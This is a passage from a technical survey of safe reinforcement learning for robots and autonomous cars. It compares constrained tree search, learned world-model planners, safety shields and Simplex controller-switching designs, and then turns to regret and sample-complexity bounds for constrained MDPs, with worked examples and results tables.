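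One hundred runs are too few to confirm a limit of 0.01, because even with no failures, the true rate could be as high as 0.03 at 95% confidence. The results are stronger evidence that a separate limit works better than a fixed penalty. On the first task, Moss and colleagues ran a version that subtracted a penalty for failure, with penalties from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of return and failure rate without a search for the right penalty.

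### RAlph and the remaining risk

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) had already added a risk prediction to AlphaZero's loop. Its algorithm, RAlph, keeps its predictions in a table with one row per state, so it learns nothing about states it has not visited. ConstrainedZero's network can generalise from visited states to similar ones.

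Like RAMCP, RAlph solves a linear program over the finished tree and may choose between actions at random. It then calculates how much risk is left for later decisions, whereas ConstrainedZero starts every decision with the full limit. Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 0.6 and the robot makes a move that destroys it half the time. If it survives, its new limit under RAlph is 0.2, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Under ConstrainedZero the limit is still 0.6, so the total risk could reach 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the robot is less cautious later than the first search predicted. ConstrainedZero is partly protected against this because its estimates include the predicted risk of later moves.

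Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with RAMCP, which learns nothing between searches, over 1,000 runs in mazes with traps. In a maze of 5 by 8 cells with a limit of 0.1, RAMCP lost the robot in 41% of runs with 500 simulations per move, while RAlph lost it in 0.1% with 100. In a maze with about 6.5 million states, RAlph's failure rate was 6.2%, still within the limit, while RAMCP ran out of time. In another maze, with a limit of zero, moving directly towards the gold risked a slip into a trap, so RAlph made the robot circle until a random slip put it on the safe side.

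Brázdil and colleagues gave up formal guarantees by using learned predictions. Their exploration rule would also be dangerous on a real machine. RAlph explores only within the limit as long as the limit seems achievable. If the linear program finds no policy within the limit during training, the training procedure treats its predictions as too pessimistic and may ignore the limit when choosing actions. This is acceptable in a simulated maze, but a real car should brake when the program finds no such policy.

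### Planning in a learned world model

ConstrainedZero and RAlph search with a simulator that engineers supply. A machine can also learn a world model from its own experience, as MuZero does. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combines such a model with a cost limit. The model compresses each camera image or sensor reading into a short list of numbers and predicts how these numbers, the reward and the cost will change after each action.

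SafeDreamer can plan in this model at every step:

1. It samples many short sequences of actions, some from the learned policy and some from a normal distribution.
2. It predicts the reward and cost of each sequence and keeps those within the cost limit.
3. It picks the sequences with the highest predicted reward. If too few are within the limit, it picks those with the lowest predicted cost from the whole sample.
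4. It centres the normal distribution on the chosen sequences and repeats the process several times, then carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the result.

Planning like this takes time, so Huang and colleagues also built a version that trains a policy on imagined 15-step runs and needs no search at run time. They report almost no safety violations on tasks from Safety Gymnasium.

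A fixed cost limit is hard to set in such a planner. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) found in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that a low limit kept the machine from exploring and a high one led to many violations. Limits on short plans are also easy to misjudge, because allowing one violation in each three-step plan could allow about 67 in a 200-step episode.

The planner SPOWL accepts a plan only if its predicted reward is at least as high as the average across the learned policy's imagined runs, and its predicted cost is no higher than their average cost. It then uses the first action of the chosen plan instead of the policy's action only if the planned action's estimated long-term reward and cost are both at least as good. The standard therefore becomes stricter as the policy gets safer. Planning supplied more than 60% of the actions.

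The table shows reward and cost per episode after five million training steps.

| Task | No cost limit | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, easier course | 27.5; 52.3 | 12.0; 10.3 | 26.9; 1.5 |
| Simple robot, harder course | 27.4; 179.0 | 5.2; 0 | 13.7; 4.8 |
| Car | 34.8; 51.2 | 6.6; 0 | 31.3; 1.0 |
| Four-legged robot | 27.9; 72.6 | 1.1; 0 | 19.0; 0.3 |

SafeDreamer often had the lower cost, but mainly because it barely attempted the task. SPOWL was less safe while it was learning. On the easier course, its cost during training averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 over five million steps. Latyshev and colleagues call these early violations the most notable limitation of their method.

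### When the model flatters unsafe actions

A search looks for plans with good predicted outcomes, so it also tends to find plans whose predictions are too optimistic. Suppose a planner examines 200 plans that would all end in a collision, and its model wrongly rates 2% of such plans as safe. The chance that at least one dangerous plan passes the safety test is then 98%. If dangerous plans are also faster, the planner will probably choose one that passed. Examining 2,000 such plans would make this worse, because about 40 would pass.

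If the controller then imitates the search, it learns the dangerous plan as an example of good driving. Only new real-world experience can correct this error, but that means accepting a crash to find out that the prediction was wrong. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) describes a driving policy that trains on futures generated by a world model, which is learned from a fixed set of recorded data. That data may contain few dangerous manoeuvres for the model to learn from.

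Latyshev and colleagues saw the effect of overly optimistic estimates in SPOWL, which trains several networks to predict future cost and combines their predictions into one training target. Using the lowest prediction underestimated the danger and led to dangerous violations, while using the highest overestimated it and worsened task performance, so they used the average. They also found that short-term cost predictions were too optimistic early in training, when unsafe steps were rare in the data.

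A designer can limit the damage from errors in learned estimates by using the estimates only to choose among actions that a separate check has found safe. An error then lowers mission utility but does not cause a collision, as long as the check is correct.

### Shields that plan the replacement

Basic model predictive shielding switches to a fixed backup controller whenever the learned controller's command would lead to a state from which the backup could not keep the robot safe. If the backup only brakes, the robot may stop in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. The learned controller also never learns from the shield how to get past the obstacle.

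Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the braking with a short search. When the shield rejects a command, a planner looks for the sequence of n + 1 actions, a₀ to aₙ, that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where every state along the way must be one from which the backup controller could still rescue the machine. Q is the learned controller's estimate of the utility after the plan ends. In their example, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, but a puddle lies beyond the planning horizon on the right. The learned estimate takes the puddle into account, so the planner goes left. If the planner finds no suitable sequence, the ordinary backup controller takes over.

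The training algorithm records a large penalty for the rejected command, and the controller also learns from the planner's replacement, so it can learn to drive around obstacles instead of stopping in front of them. Over 13 test tasks, the trained controller triggered the shield 76% less often and received 29% more reward than with basic model predictive shielding.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a bound on how much utility the machine loses by following the planner instead of the best possible policy. The bound shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, but computing time also grows exponentially. As in the basic method, the safety proof holds only if the machine starts in a recoverable state and the simulator is exact.

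In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) use a safety shield to plan replacement actions for a controller that has finished training. Dyna-Q keeps a table of estimated utilities for every state and action and updates it from both real and simulated steps. If the controller's choices are not provably safe for the next N steps, the shield copies the part of the table that covers nearby states. It then simulates many moves from those states, replacing unsafe ones, and updates the copy. The machine follows the updated copy, but the shield still checks the action before the machine carries it out.

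In one test, new obstacles blocked the route that the controller had learned on a small grid. Without a shield, the robot hit them, and with a shield that only stopped it, the robot got stuck. With the predictive shield at N = 1, the robot reached the goal on a path that was on average 6% longer than the shortest one, including some random moves that help it escape from loops. This took about 1.15 seconds per step, compared with 0.72 for a controller retrained on the new grid.

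In a second test, a gate stayed closed until the third step. The simple shield did best because waiting happened to be the right choice. Jin and colleagues note that it would also keep waiting if the gate never opened. Their method assumes that a safe fallback controller is available, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best path when obstacles move. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of their grid.

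### Switching the search off

The controller keeps the improvement without the search only if it has learned from the search. In ConstrainedZero, most of the improvement remains. The policy head alone had almost the same failure rates as the full method and 94 to 99% of its return on two of the tasks. On the aircraft task, the return fell from −0.74 to −0.86, the only difference in return that is clearly larger than the statistical error. A small on-board computer could therefore run the policy head alone, with the search used only during training.

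This result comes from the simulator in which the network was trained. Without the search, no part of ConstrainedZero checks an action against the failure limit before the machine takes it. In an unfamiliar situation, the policy head still produces an action, which may be a bad one. The failure head is not a safe substitute. When Moss and colleagues used it alone to choose actions, looking one step ahead, the machine failed in 80% of runs on the first task. On the carbon storage task, it never failed but earned nothing.

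Jin and colleagues' shield does not permanently improve the learned controller, because it never changes the original table. Without the shield, the robot would hit the new obstacles again. Jin and colleagues left the table unchanged because Dyna-Q performs poorly when its model is wrong, for instance when a move that was unsafe at first becomes safe later.

In some designs, learning improves the search rather than the reverse. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) describes one for motorway driving, first presented at a conference in 2023. Fast model predictive control normally refines its previous plan, so it can miss a better manoeuvre that requires a very different path, such as passing a car on the other side. In SRMPC, a learned policy proposes a complete path, which the planner then refines. The table shows the share of 1,000 simulated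 runs that ended with the car colliding or leaving the road.

| Controller | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| Model predictive control alone | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| Both together | 21.5% | 35.3% |

The learned policy never trained on the planner's solutions, so the planner contributes nothing once it is switched off. Even with the planner on, the vehicle crashed or left the road in more than a fifth of the runs in light traffic. The planner's collision constraints are soft, so it can break them, with a penalty, when it finds no other solution.

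Banerjee and colleagues' controller learns from its planner, but even after the 76% reduction, the shield must still reject some commands. Their safety proof covers the controller and the shield together, so the guarantee no longer holds if an engineer removes the shield after training.

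## When should control pass between the learned controller and a safer one?

A learned controller that still makes some unsafe choices can drive only if another controller is ready to take over. Model predictive shielding chooses between the two at every step, but frequent switching leads to poor driving. Some engineers therefore treat the handover as a separate decision, with one rule for taking control from the learned controller and another for returning it.

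### The Simplex architecture

The idea of switching to a safer controller comes from work on software updates. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described the Simplex architecture for factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because a faulty update could be disastrous. Running several copies and taking a majority vote did not help, because if engineers updated a minority of the computers, the old versions outvoted the new one, and if they updated the majority, a bug in the new version brought down the system. Simplex instead pairs controllers that behave differently but meet the same safety requirements. The paper's example is the oxygen mask in an airliner, which differs from a pressurised cabin but also keeps the passengers alive.

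A Simplex system consists of a high-performing but unverified controller, a simple verified backup controller, and a switching rule. As in model predictive shielding, the switching rule allows a command only if the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can do this. It is usually smaller than the safe set, because a simple backup can't keep the machine safe from every state where a perfect controller could.

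In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a short verified program checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. Engineers can check whether a vehicle could still recover from the state a steering command leads to, even though they can't check the command itself for correctness as they can a sorted list. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight software is supposed to stay within the conditions that a second controller, based on the older Boeing 747, can handle.

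The backup only helps if faults in the unverified software can't corrupt it and if it always runs on time, so Sha lists both among the properties engineers must verify. The backup does not need to be able to complete the mission. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difference between the two controllers fundamental to Simplex, since a backup that only brakes is much easier to prove safe than one that can also make deliveries.

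### Why giving control back is harder

In the original Simplex designs, the unverified controller stayed off after a switch until a person turned it on again. This is safe, but a rover that has braked in front of a rock then waits there for its operator. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a switching rule that returns control to the unverified controller once the machine is safe and stable, though this condition is difficult to define.

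The simplest rule is to return control as soon as the learned controller's next command is recoverable, but the network will probably repeat its mistake a moment later because the situation has barely changed. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in a simulation of two connected water tanks. The unverified controller always kept the inflow high and the backup kept closing the valve to prevent an overflow, so control passed rapidly back and forth while the tanks were nearly full.

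The rule for returning control therefore has to be stricter than the rule for taking over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a simulated rover that has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at up to 1.6 m/s². The backup takes over if the next command would leave the nearest obstacle closer than the braking distance plus 0.21 metres, which at top speed is 0.2 + 0.21 = 0.41 metres. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps at top speed, so the backup can't be needed again for at least the next four steps.

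A distance rule does not depend on what the learned controller is about to do. Phan and colleagues' other rule simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control to it only if none of its commands would trigger the backup. The network can then regain control close to a rock if it would steer the rover away.

Phan and colleagues write that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, because the check on each command continues after the return. This is true as long as the check is sound. If the check is only an estimate, returning too early exposes the machine to the danger it had just escaped. The system has more time to decide on a return than on a takeover, which may have to happen within a fraction of a second. The backup can drive for several seconds while a computer works out whether to return.

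The handover can also cause trouble, for instance if the car is going too fast for the backup controller to handle. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids a sudden change by using a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. But if one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, averaging their commands would steer the car into it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives the difficulty of certifying such blends as one reason to prefer switching.

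### Dynamic simplex

Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, use the spare time for a tree search. They model the choice of controller as a semi-Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process in which the time between decisions varies. A decision is due whenever the car enters a new stretch of road, the weather or traffic changes, a component fails, or a monitor's output changes. The only choice is whether to switch controllers, and each option receives the score

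α₁ · speed − α₂ · collision likelihood − α₃ · switching cost.

Luo and colleagues manually tuned the weights, the α's, to 1, 1 and 0.5. The speed is a normalised average. The switching cost is zero up to the first switch, then grows with the number of switches so far.

1. If the learned controller is driving, a neural network estimates the speed and collision likelihood of both controllers in the present conditions. The backup takes over if its score is higher. The switching cost does not count here, so it can't discourage a takeover.
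2. If the backup is driving, a Monte Carlo tree search simulates the next three stretches of road 500 times. Separate models generate possible weather, traffic, camera failures and alarms, and at each simulated event the search may keep or change the controller. It returns control if this gives the highest total score, with later scores counting for less.
3. Fixed rules limit where a return may happen. It may happen on main roads, overpasses and motorways, but not at junctions, on roundabouts or during lane changes.

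Suppose the rain stops briefly while the backup is driving, but more is likely before a sharp bend. A rule based only on current conditions would return control to the learned controller now and take it away again before the bend. The tree search simulates both switches, so it can find that waiting until after the bend is better.

### Monitors for faults and unfamiliar inputs

The estimates are only useful if the car detects that something is wrong. One of Luo and colleagues' monitors reports a blocked camera when connected patches of black pixels cover more than 10% of the image. The car must also distinguish temporary faults, such as glare, from those that last until repair, such as a broken lens, because only temporary faults can end in the search's simulated futures.

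Another monitor detects images unlike the training data. A network compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, which works poorly for scenes it has not learned. The monitor converts the reconstruction error into a p-value, roughly the share of familiar images with an error at least as large. One small p-value may be chance, so the monitor combines the p-values of successive images into a number that grows when small values keep coming, and raises an alarm when this number stays large. This reduces false alarms but takes a few images, so the monitor would react late to a sudden change, such as a car driving into thick smoke.

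### Thirty runs per track

The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator. The learned controller drove with three cameras, and the backup was an autopilot that received extra information from the simulator. Luo and colleagues compared dynamic simplex with each controller alone, a one-way rule that never returned control, and a two-way rule that looked one step ahead in both directions. Each setup drove every track 30 times. In a second set of runs, the centre camera became blocked at a random time and stayed blocked. The table shows how many of the 30 runs the car did not finish, first without and then with the blocked camera.

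| Controller | Downtown | Suburb | Motorway | Tunnel and city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 30; 30 | 1; 5 | 1; 28 | 0; 9 |
| Autopilot alone | 0; 0 | 30; 30 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| One-way switching | 0; 0 | 30; 30 | 1; 0 | 0; 1 |
| Two-way, one step ahead | 2; 10 | 0; 15 | 1; 8 | 0; 0 |
| Dynamic simplex | 1; 0 | 0; 6 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |

Dynamic simplex was the most reliable overall, failing to finish one run in 120 without the fault and six with it. When the cameras worked, it switched back less often than the one-step rule, and its median time on the motorway track was 362 seconds, compared with 565 for one-way switching and 291 for the learned controller alone. With the blocked camera, it was only 3 to 4% faster than one-way switching on the downtown and motorway tracks. On the tunnel track, the median times of all five controllers are identical to a hundredth of a second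 with and without the fault, probably because of a copying error.

Luo and colleagues score safety from 0 to 1. Half of the score is the share of the route completed, and the rest is for avoiding collisions with vehicles and with other objects. Dynamic simplex had a median score of 1 on every track, but a median can stay at 1 even when a fifth of the runs fail. On the suburban track, six of the 30 runs with the blocked camera did not finish.

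The next table shows how the number of simulations per decision affected the results.

| Simulations | Computing time | Travel time | Average safety score | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 s | 235 s | 0.95 | 6.25 |
| 500 | 0.94 s | 197 s | 1 | 5.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.64 s | 232 s | 1 | 5.00 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 231 s | 1 | 3.33 |

A delay of 0.94 seconds is acceptable while the backup drives, but would be far too long for an emergency takeover. Searching longer reduced the number of switches but did not make trips faster, perhaps because the car spent more time under the backup's control. The fixed rules about where to return also seem to matter, since the tree search left four of 30 motorway runs unfinished without them and none with them.

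### A weight instead of a limit

Dynamic simplex has no safety limit. Suppose the learned controller has a speed of 0.8 and a collision likelihood of 0.2, and the backup has a speed of 0.5 and a collision likelihood of 0.01. The learned controller then scores 0.6 and the backup 0.49, so the learned controller stays in control although it is 20 times as likely to crash. A larger α₂ would reverse this decision, but an engineer could not tell from it, or from any fixed penalty, what collision rate to expect. A search with a risk limit, such as Threshold UCT, could in principle choose between the controllers instead, though its limit would also apply only to estimated risks.

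Luo and colleagues write that their data-driven approach is not verifiable. They assume that engineers will add verified conditions for handing control to the backup before using the approach on a real vehicle, but the experiments had none. Given enough time, the tree search converges to the best choice, but only within its own model of weather, traffic and faults. The collision estimates came from 164 hours of driving in the simulator, so the tests don't show how the rule would work on roads that were not in the network's training data.

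A Simplex guarantee depends on a verified backup, but the backup autopilot here never finished the suburban track, and one-way switching failed there too. The two-way rules succeeded there because they returned control to the learned controller. To save computation, the two controllers don't run at the same time, so a newly selected controller must first warm up in the background. In a proven design, however, the backup must be able to take over within one control step.

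### Retraining after a switch

Switching back makes more sense if the learned controller has improved in the meantime. In the Neural Simplex architecture, Phan and colleagues retrain it while the backup controller is in control. At each step, the learned controller proposes a command, and a one-step simulation predicts the resulting state without the machine carrying out the command. The training algorithm records the result, with a large penalty if the state is unrecoverable. Retraining does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the switching rule still checks every command afterward.

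It is important for a learned controller to train on the dangerous commands it proposes. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated pendulum in two ways. When a filter replaced every unrecoverable command and the algorithm learned only from the replacement, the finished controller proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When the algorithm learned from the unrecoverable command and a penalty for it, the finished controller never proposed one. Training the controller to imitate the backup would also be safe, but they warn that it could then perform as poorly as the backup.

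They then let the rover drive 10,000 times with the full system. The backup took over in 456 runs and drove for 70,974 steps, each of which updated the network. Afterwards, they tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
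| Out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Target reached | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The retraining helped more than continuing the original training with three million more samples, probably because it concentrated on the states where the network had gone wrong. But even the final network proposed an unrecoverable command in eight runs, so the rover still needs its backup. Luo and colleagues object that running both controllers and training a network during operation greatly increases the computing load. The guarantee also depends on the one-step simulation being correct.

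*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies the same idea to learning on the real machine, so simulator errors no longer affect training. A verified controller backs up the learning one and corrects any unsafe behavior it has learned.

### Enlarging the recoverable region

Some switches to the backup controller are unnecessary and happen only because engineers have proven it safe in too few states. Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small proven region and enlarge it during operation. In their example, a system must keep a quantity x between −3 and 8. The initial proof covers values from −1 to 2, but the unverified controller chooses an action that would move x to 4. A computer verifies that the backup would be safe from there and extends the region to 4.

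Next, the controller proposes moving x to 6. From there, the backup would let x keep rising past 8, so the proof fails. A repair program then searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the proven region. It finds two "down" commands that bring x back to 4, verifies them and adds them to the backup. The region now extends to 6, and a second repair extends it to 8. Maderbacher and colleagues prove that whatever was safe before an extension or a repair remains safe afterward.

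They also simulated a racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. Computing the first region took about 20 minutes, each later proof less than a second, and the ordinary check before each command about 10 milliseconds. If a computer can't finish a proof in time, the backup controller drives and the result becomes available for the next lap. The car needed many proofs on its first lap and about 40 on each later lap. Repairs were much slower, with ten laps taking 4 hours of computing for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment.

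Unlike dynamic simplex, this method has a safety proof, but the proof only covers the model. The simulated car is a point that can change speed instantly, and its backup controller steers to the middle of the track and stops. A real car takes time to stop, so a region proven safe for the model would include states from which a real car leaves the track.

The switching rule also depends on obstacle locations, which often come from another neural network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex architecture to perception, where learned and safety components cooperate.

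### Planning after the surroundings have changed

A monitor may detect that conditions have changed without identifying how. If the car soon learns how the new surface behaves on some roads, handing control to the backup everywhere would be unnecessarily cautious. *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ADA-MCTS, a tree search that adjusts its caution separately for each state and action.

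The machine has an old model of its surroundings and, after the surroundings change, learns a new one from what happens. For each simulated action, the search compares the two models' uncertainty, both from lack of data and from randomness in the surroundings. If the new model is about as certain as the old one, the search samples the outcome from the new model as usual. Otherwise it assumes the worst outcome possible under the old model.

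In one test, a simulated machine had to walk along a cliff. At first, it moved in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slipped sideways. This probability then changed, and the only information the machine received was that something was different. The table gives the average discounted reward for three of the changes. Worst-case search always plans for the worst possible outcome, and its column shows the better of two versions.

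| New probability | Ordinary search, old model | Worst-case search, old model | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Caution helped when the ground became more slippery. When slipping stopped altogether, the controller that always assumed the worst case received no reward, while ADA-MCTS became less cautious as it gathered data. ADA-MCTS still received less reward than ordinary search because its early caution wasted time. On a bridge where no route was safe, caution gave no clear advantage.

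These tests changed how likely each outcome was but did not add any that the old model had ruled out. A burst tyre can make a car swerve in ways that its old model excludes, and the worst outcome in that model would then be milder than what could really happen. The search was also slow, taking an average of 6.7 seconds per decision on a frozen lake of 4 by 4 squares, so a car would need a backup controller to drive while the search ran.

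## What does staying safe cost in performance and learning time?

A safety limit reduces a machine's performance even when the machine has complete information about its surroundings, because the limit rules out some useful actions. If the machine has to learn, it also needs extra trials to find the best policy within the limit. While its information is incomplete, a cautious shield also blocks some harmless actions.

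The car behind the lorry shows how these losses add up. Without a limit on collision probability, it would overtake at once, for an average utility of 6. The best policy with a collision probability of at most 0.002 has an average utility of 4.22, so the limit lowers utility by 1.78. Suppose the car has waited for a gap 1,000 times without a collision and has never overtaken at once. A shield that relies on the 95% range has to assume that waiting for a gap carries a risk of up to 0.0037. It can let the car wait for a gap in only 54% of encounters and must keep it behind the lorry in the rest, which reduces average utility to about 2.62. More trials would recover this further loss of 1.60, which comes from missing data, but not the 1.78 lost to the limit itself.

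A shield can also be too cautious because of its model. If the wall robot's shield allows for ice but the floor is dry, the shield blocks harmless accelerations from speed 2 to speed 3 when there are 6, 7 or 8 free cells. This continues as long as the model stays the same.

### Regret and cumulative violation

Researchers measure the cost of learning with two running totals. Regret is the utility that the machine has missed so far by not following the best policy within the limit. Cumulative violation is the total by which its policies have exceeded the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define them over K episodes as

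regret = Σ [J* − J(πₖ)]₊ and violation = Σ [C(πₖ) − d]₊.

Here πₖ is the policy in episode k, J* is the utility of the best policy within the limit, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

OptCMDP is an algorithm for learning in problems with a finite number of states and unknown transition probabilities, rewards and costs. It considers every model consistent with the data so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. It is optimistic about harm as well as reward, so it tries risky actions until the data show that they are too risky.

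Efroni and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both totals then grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, a total violation of 10 after 100 episodes would reach 100 after 10,000 episodes, while the average per episode would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Each halving of the average takes four times as many episodes, and the total keeps growing.

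For Lagrangian algorithms, Efroni and colleagues could prove this only for a weaker measure, which omits the ₊ and so lets an episode below the limit cancel one above it. In the lorry example with an adjustable penalty, the car waited in eight rounds out of nine, at 0.001 below the limit, and overtook at once in the ninth, at 0.008 above it. These differences add up to zero over the nine rounds, and so does the regret, because waiting earns 0.22 too little eight times and overtaking at once earns 1.78 too much once. The violation with the ₊ still grows by 0.008 every nine rounds, and so in proportion to K. When Efroni and colleagues wrote, it was an open question whether Lagrangian methods can have the stronger guarantee.

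### Learning without exceeding the limit

A growing total of violations is unacceptable on a real road. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show that a machine can avoid it if it starts with a policy π₀ whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the limit d. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The machine follows π₀ until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d.
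2. From then on, the algorithm considers every policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most d.
3. Among these, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of utility, runs it for an episode and updates the estimates.

SafeOpt also needs a safe start, but it certifies settings one by one, whereas Liu and colleagues' algorithm can mix policies at random. Suppose the car behind the lorry starts by staying behind, and its pessimistic estimate of the crash risk of doing so has fallen to 0.001. Even if it must assume that overtaking immediately always ends in a crash, it may overtake immediately in about one encounter in 1,000 and still have an average risk of 0.002. This gives it data on a manoeuvre that would be forbidden if each action were checked separately.

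By zero violation, Liu and colleagues mean that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Crashes are still possible. The regret still grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes, but its bound contains an extra factor of H/(d − c₀), where H is the number of steps per episode, d is the limit and c₀ is the starting policy's expected cost. If H is 50 and c₀ is 5 below the limit, the factor is 10. Since the average regret falls as 1/√K, reaching the same average could take 100 times as many episodes.

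These bounds describe how learning time grows, but they are much too loose to predict it. In a problem with 100 states, 3 actions, 50 steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret can't exceed 50 per episode. Without constants and logarithms, the bound on OptCMDP's total regret is H²√(S³AK), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. Averaged over episodes, this bound falls below 50 only after 7.5 billion episodes. The bound for Liu and colleagues' algorithm, with a slack of 5, does so only after 750 billion. Real learning may be far quicker, but these theorems don't prove that it is.

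Liu and colleagues also cover a machine that starts without a safe policy but is given the cost of one. Their second algorithm adds a safety margin to the cost, which makes the Lagrangian penalty grow faster, and shrinks the margin as the machine learns. The total violation then stays below a constant, however many episodes follow. But the machine exceeds the limit in early episodes, and the total counts later episodes below the limit as offsetting those violations. The constant is also very large, because it assumes the worst possible violation for about H⁴S³A/(d − c₀)² episodes, which is again 750 billion in the same example. A safe starting policy is therefore far more useful for a vehicle than this guarantee.

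### Nearly meeting the limit and strictly meeting it

A machine that trains in a simulator can exceed the limit without harm, so the engineer mainly needs to know how many simulated steps it takes to find a good policy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, assume a simulator that can return a random next state for any state and action. They compare two goals. In both, the final policy's utility must be within ε of the best. A policy that nearly meets the limit may exceed it by up to ε, while one that strictly meets it may not exceed it at all. Apart from constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples needed are

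- nearly: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)
- strictly: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

The slack ζ is the difference between the limit d and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. The first number is the same as for a problem with no limit, so requiring the policy to nearly meet the limit does not increase it. The table applies both formulas to a problem with 100 states, 3 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, where utility and cost are each at most 10.

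| Slack ζ | Nearly meeting the limit | Strictly meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 7.5 million |
| 1 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 120 million |

Halving the slack ζ from 1 to 0.5 quadruples the number of samples needed to meet the limit strictly. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound by constructing problems in which every algorithm needs at least this many samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ζ in the worst case.

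The algorithm has to aim below the limit to allow for errors in its estimates, and this margin reduces utility more when the slack is small. In the lorry example, the Lagrange multiplier (the utility lost per unit of reduction in the limit) is 222 at a limit of 0.002, so a margin of 0.0002 reduces utility by about 0.04. At a limit of 0.001, the slack is half as large, and the car can reduce its risk only by staying behind more often. The multiplier is then 3,000, and the same margin reduces utility by 0.6.

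In general, each unit of safety margin can reduce utility by as much as the greatest possible utility, 1/(1 − γ), divided by the slack ζ. To lose no more than ε, the algorithm must therefore keep both its margin and its estimation error near ε(1 − γ)ζ. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the slack means the algorithm needs half the error and four times as many samples.

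The difference between the two goals is smaller in practice than it looks in the table, because a tolerance of 1 is useless when the slack is only 0.5. An engineer who wanted the cost to be at most 0.05 above the limit would set ε to 0.05. Nearly meeting the limit would then also take 120 million samples, although the policy's utility would be closer to the best. For rare harms such as collisions, both goals take many samples.

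The strict guarantee covers only the final policy, which is a mixture. The algorithm returns a list of policies and picks one at random. The limit holds for their average, so some of them may exceed it, as in the lorry example.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) extends the result to machines that run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward per step, and finds the same factor of 1/(ε²ζ²). *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends it to several limits at once. With three limits instead of one, its bound is 3 times as large for nearly meeting them and 27 times as large for strictly meeting them, though the larger increase may come from the method of proof.

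If the limit on collisions is zero, the slack is also zero, because no policy can have a negative collision risk. The formula for strictly meeting the limit then gives no finite number of samples. A machine with such a limit needs prior knowledge of which outcomes are possible, which a classical shield's model supplies.

### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

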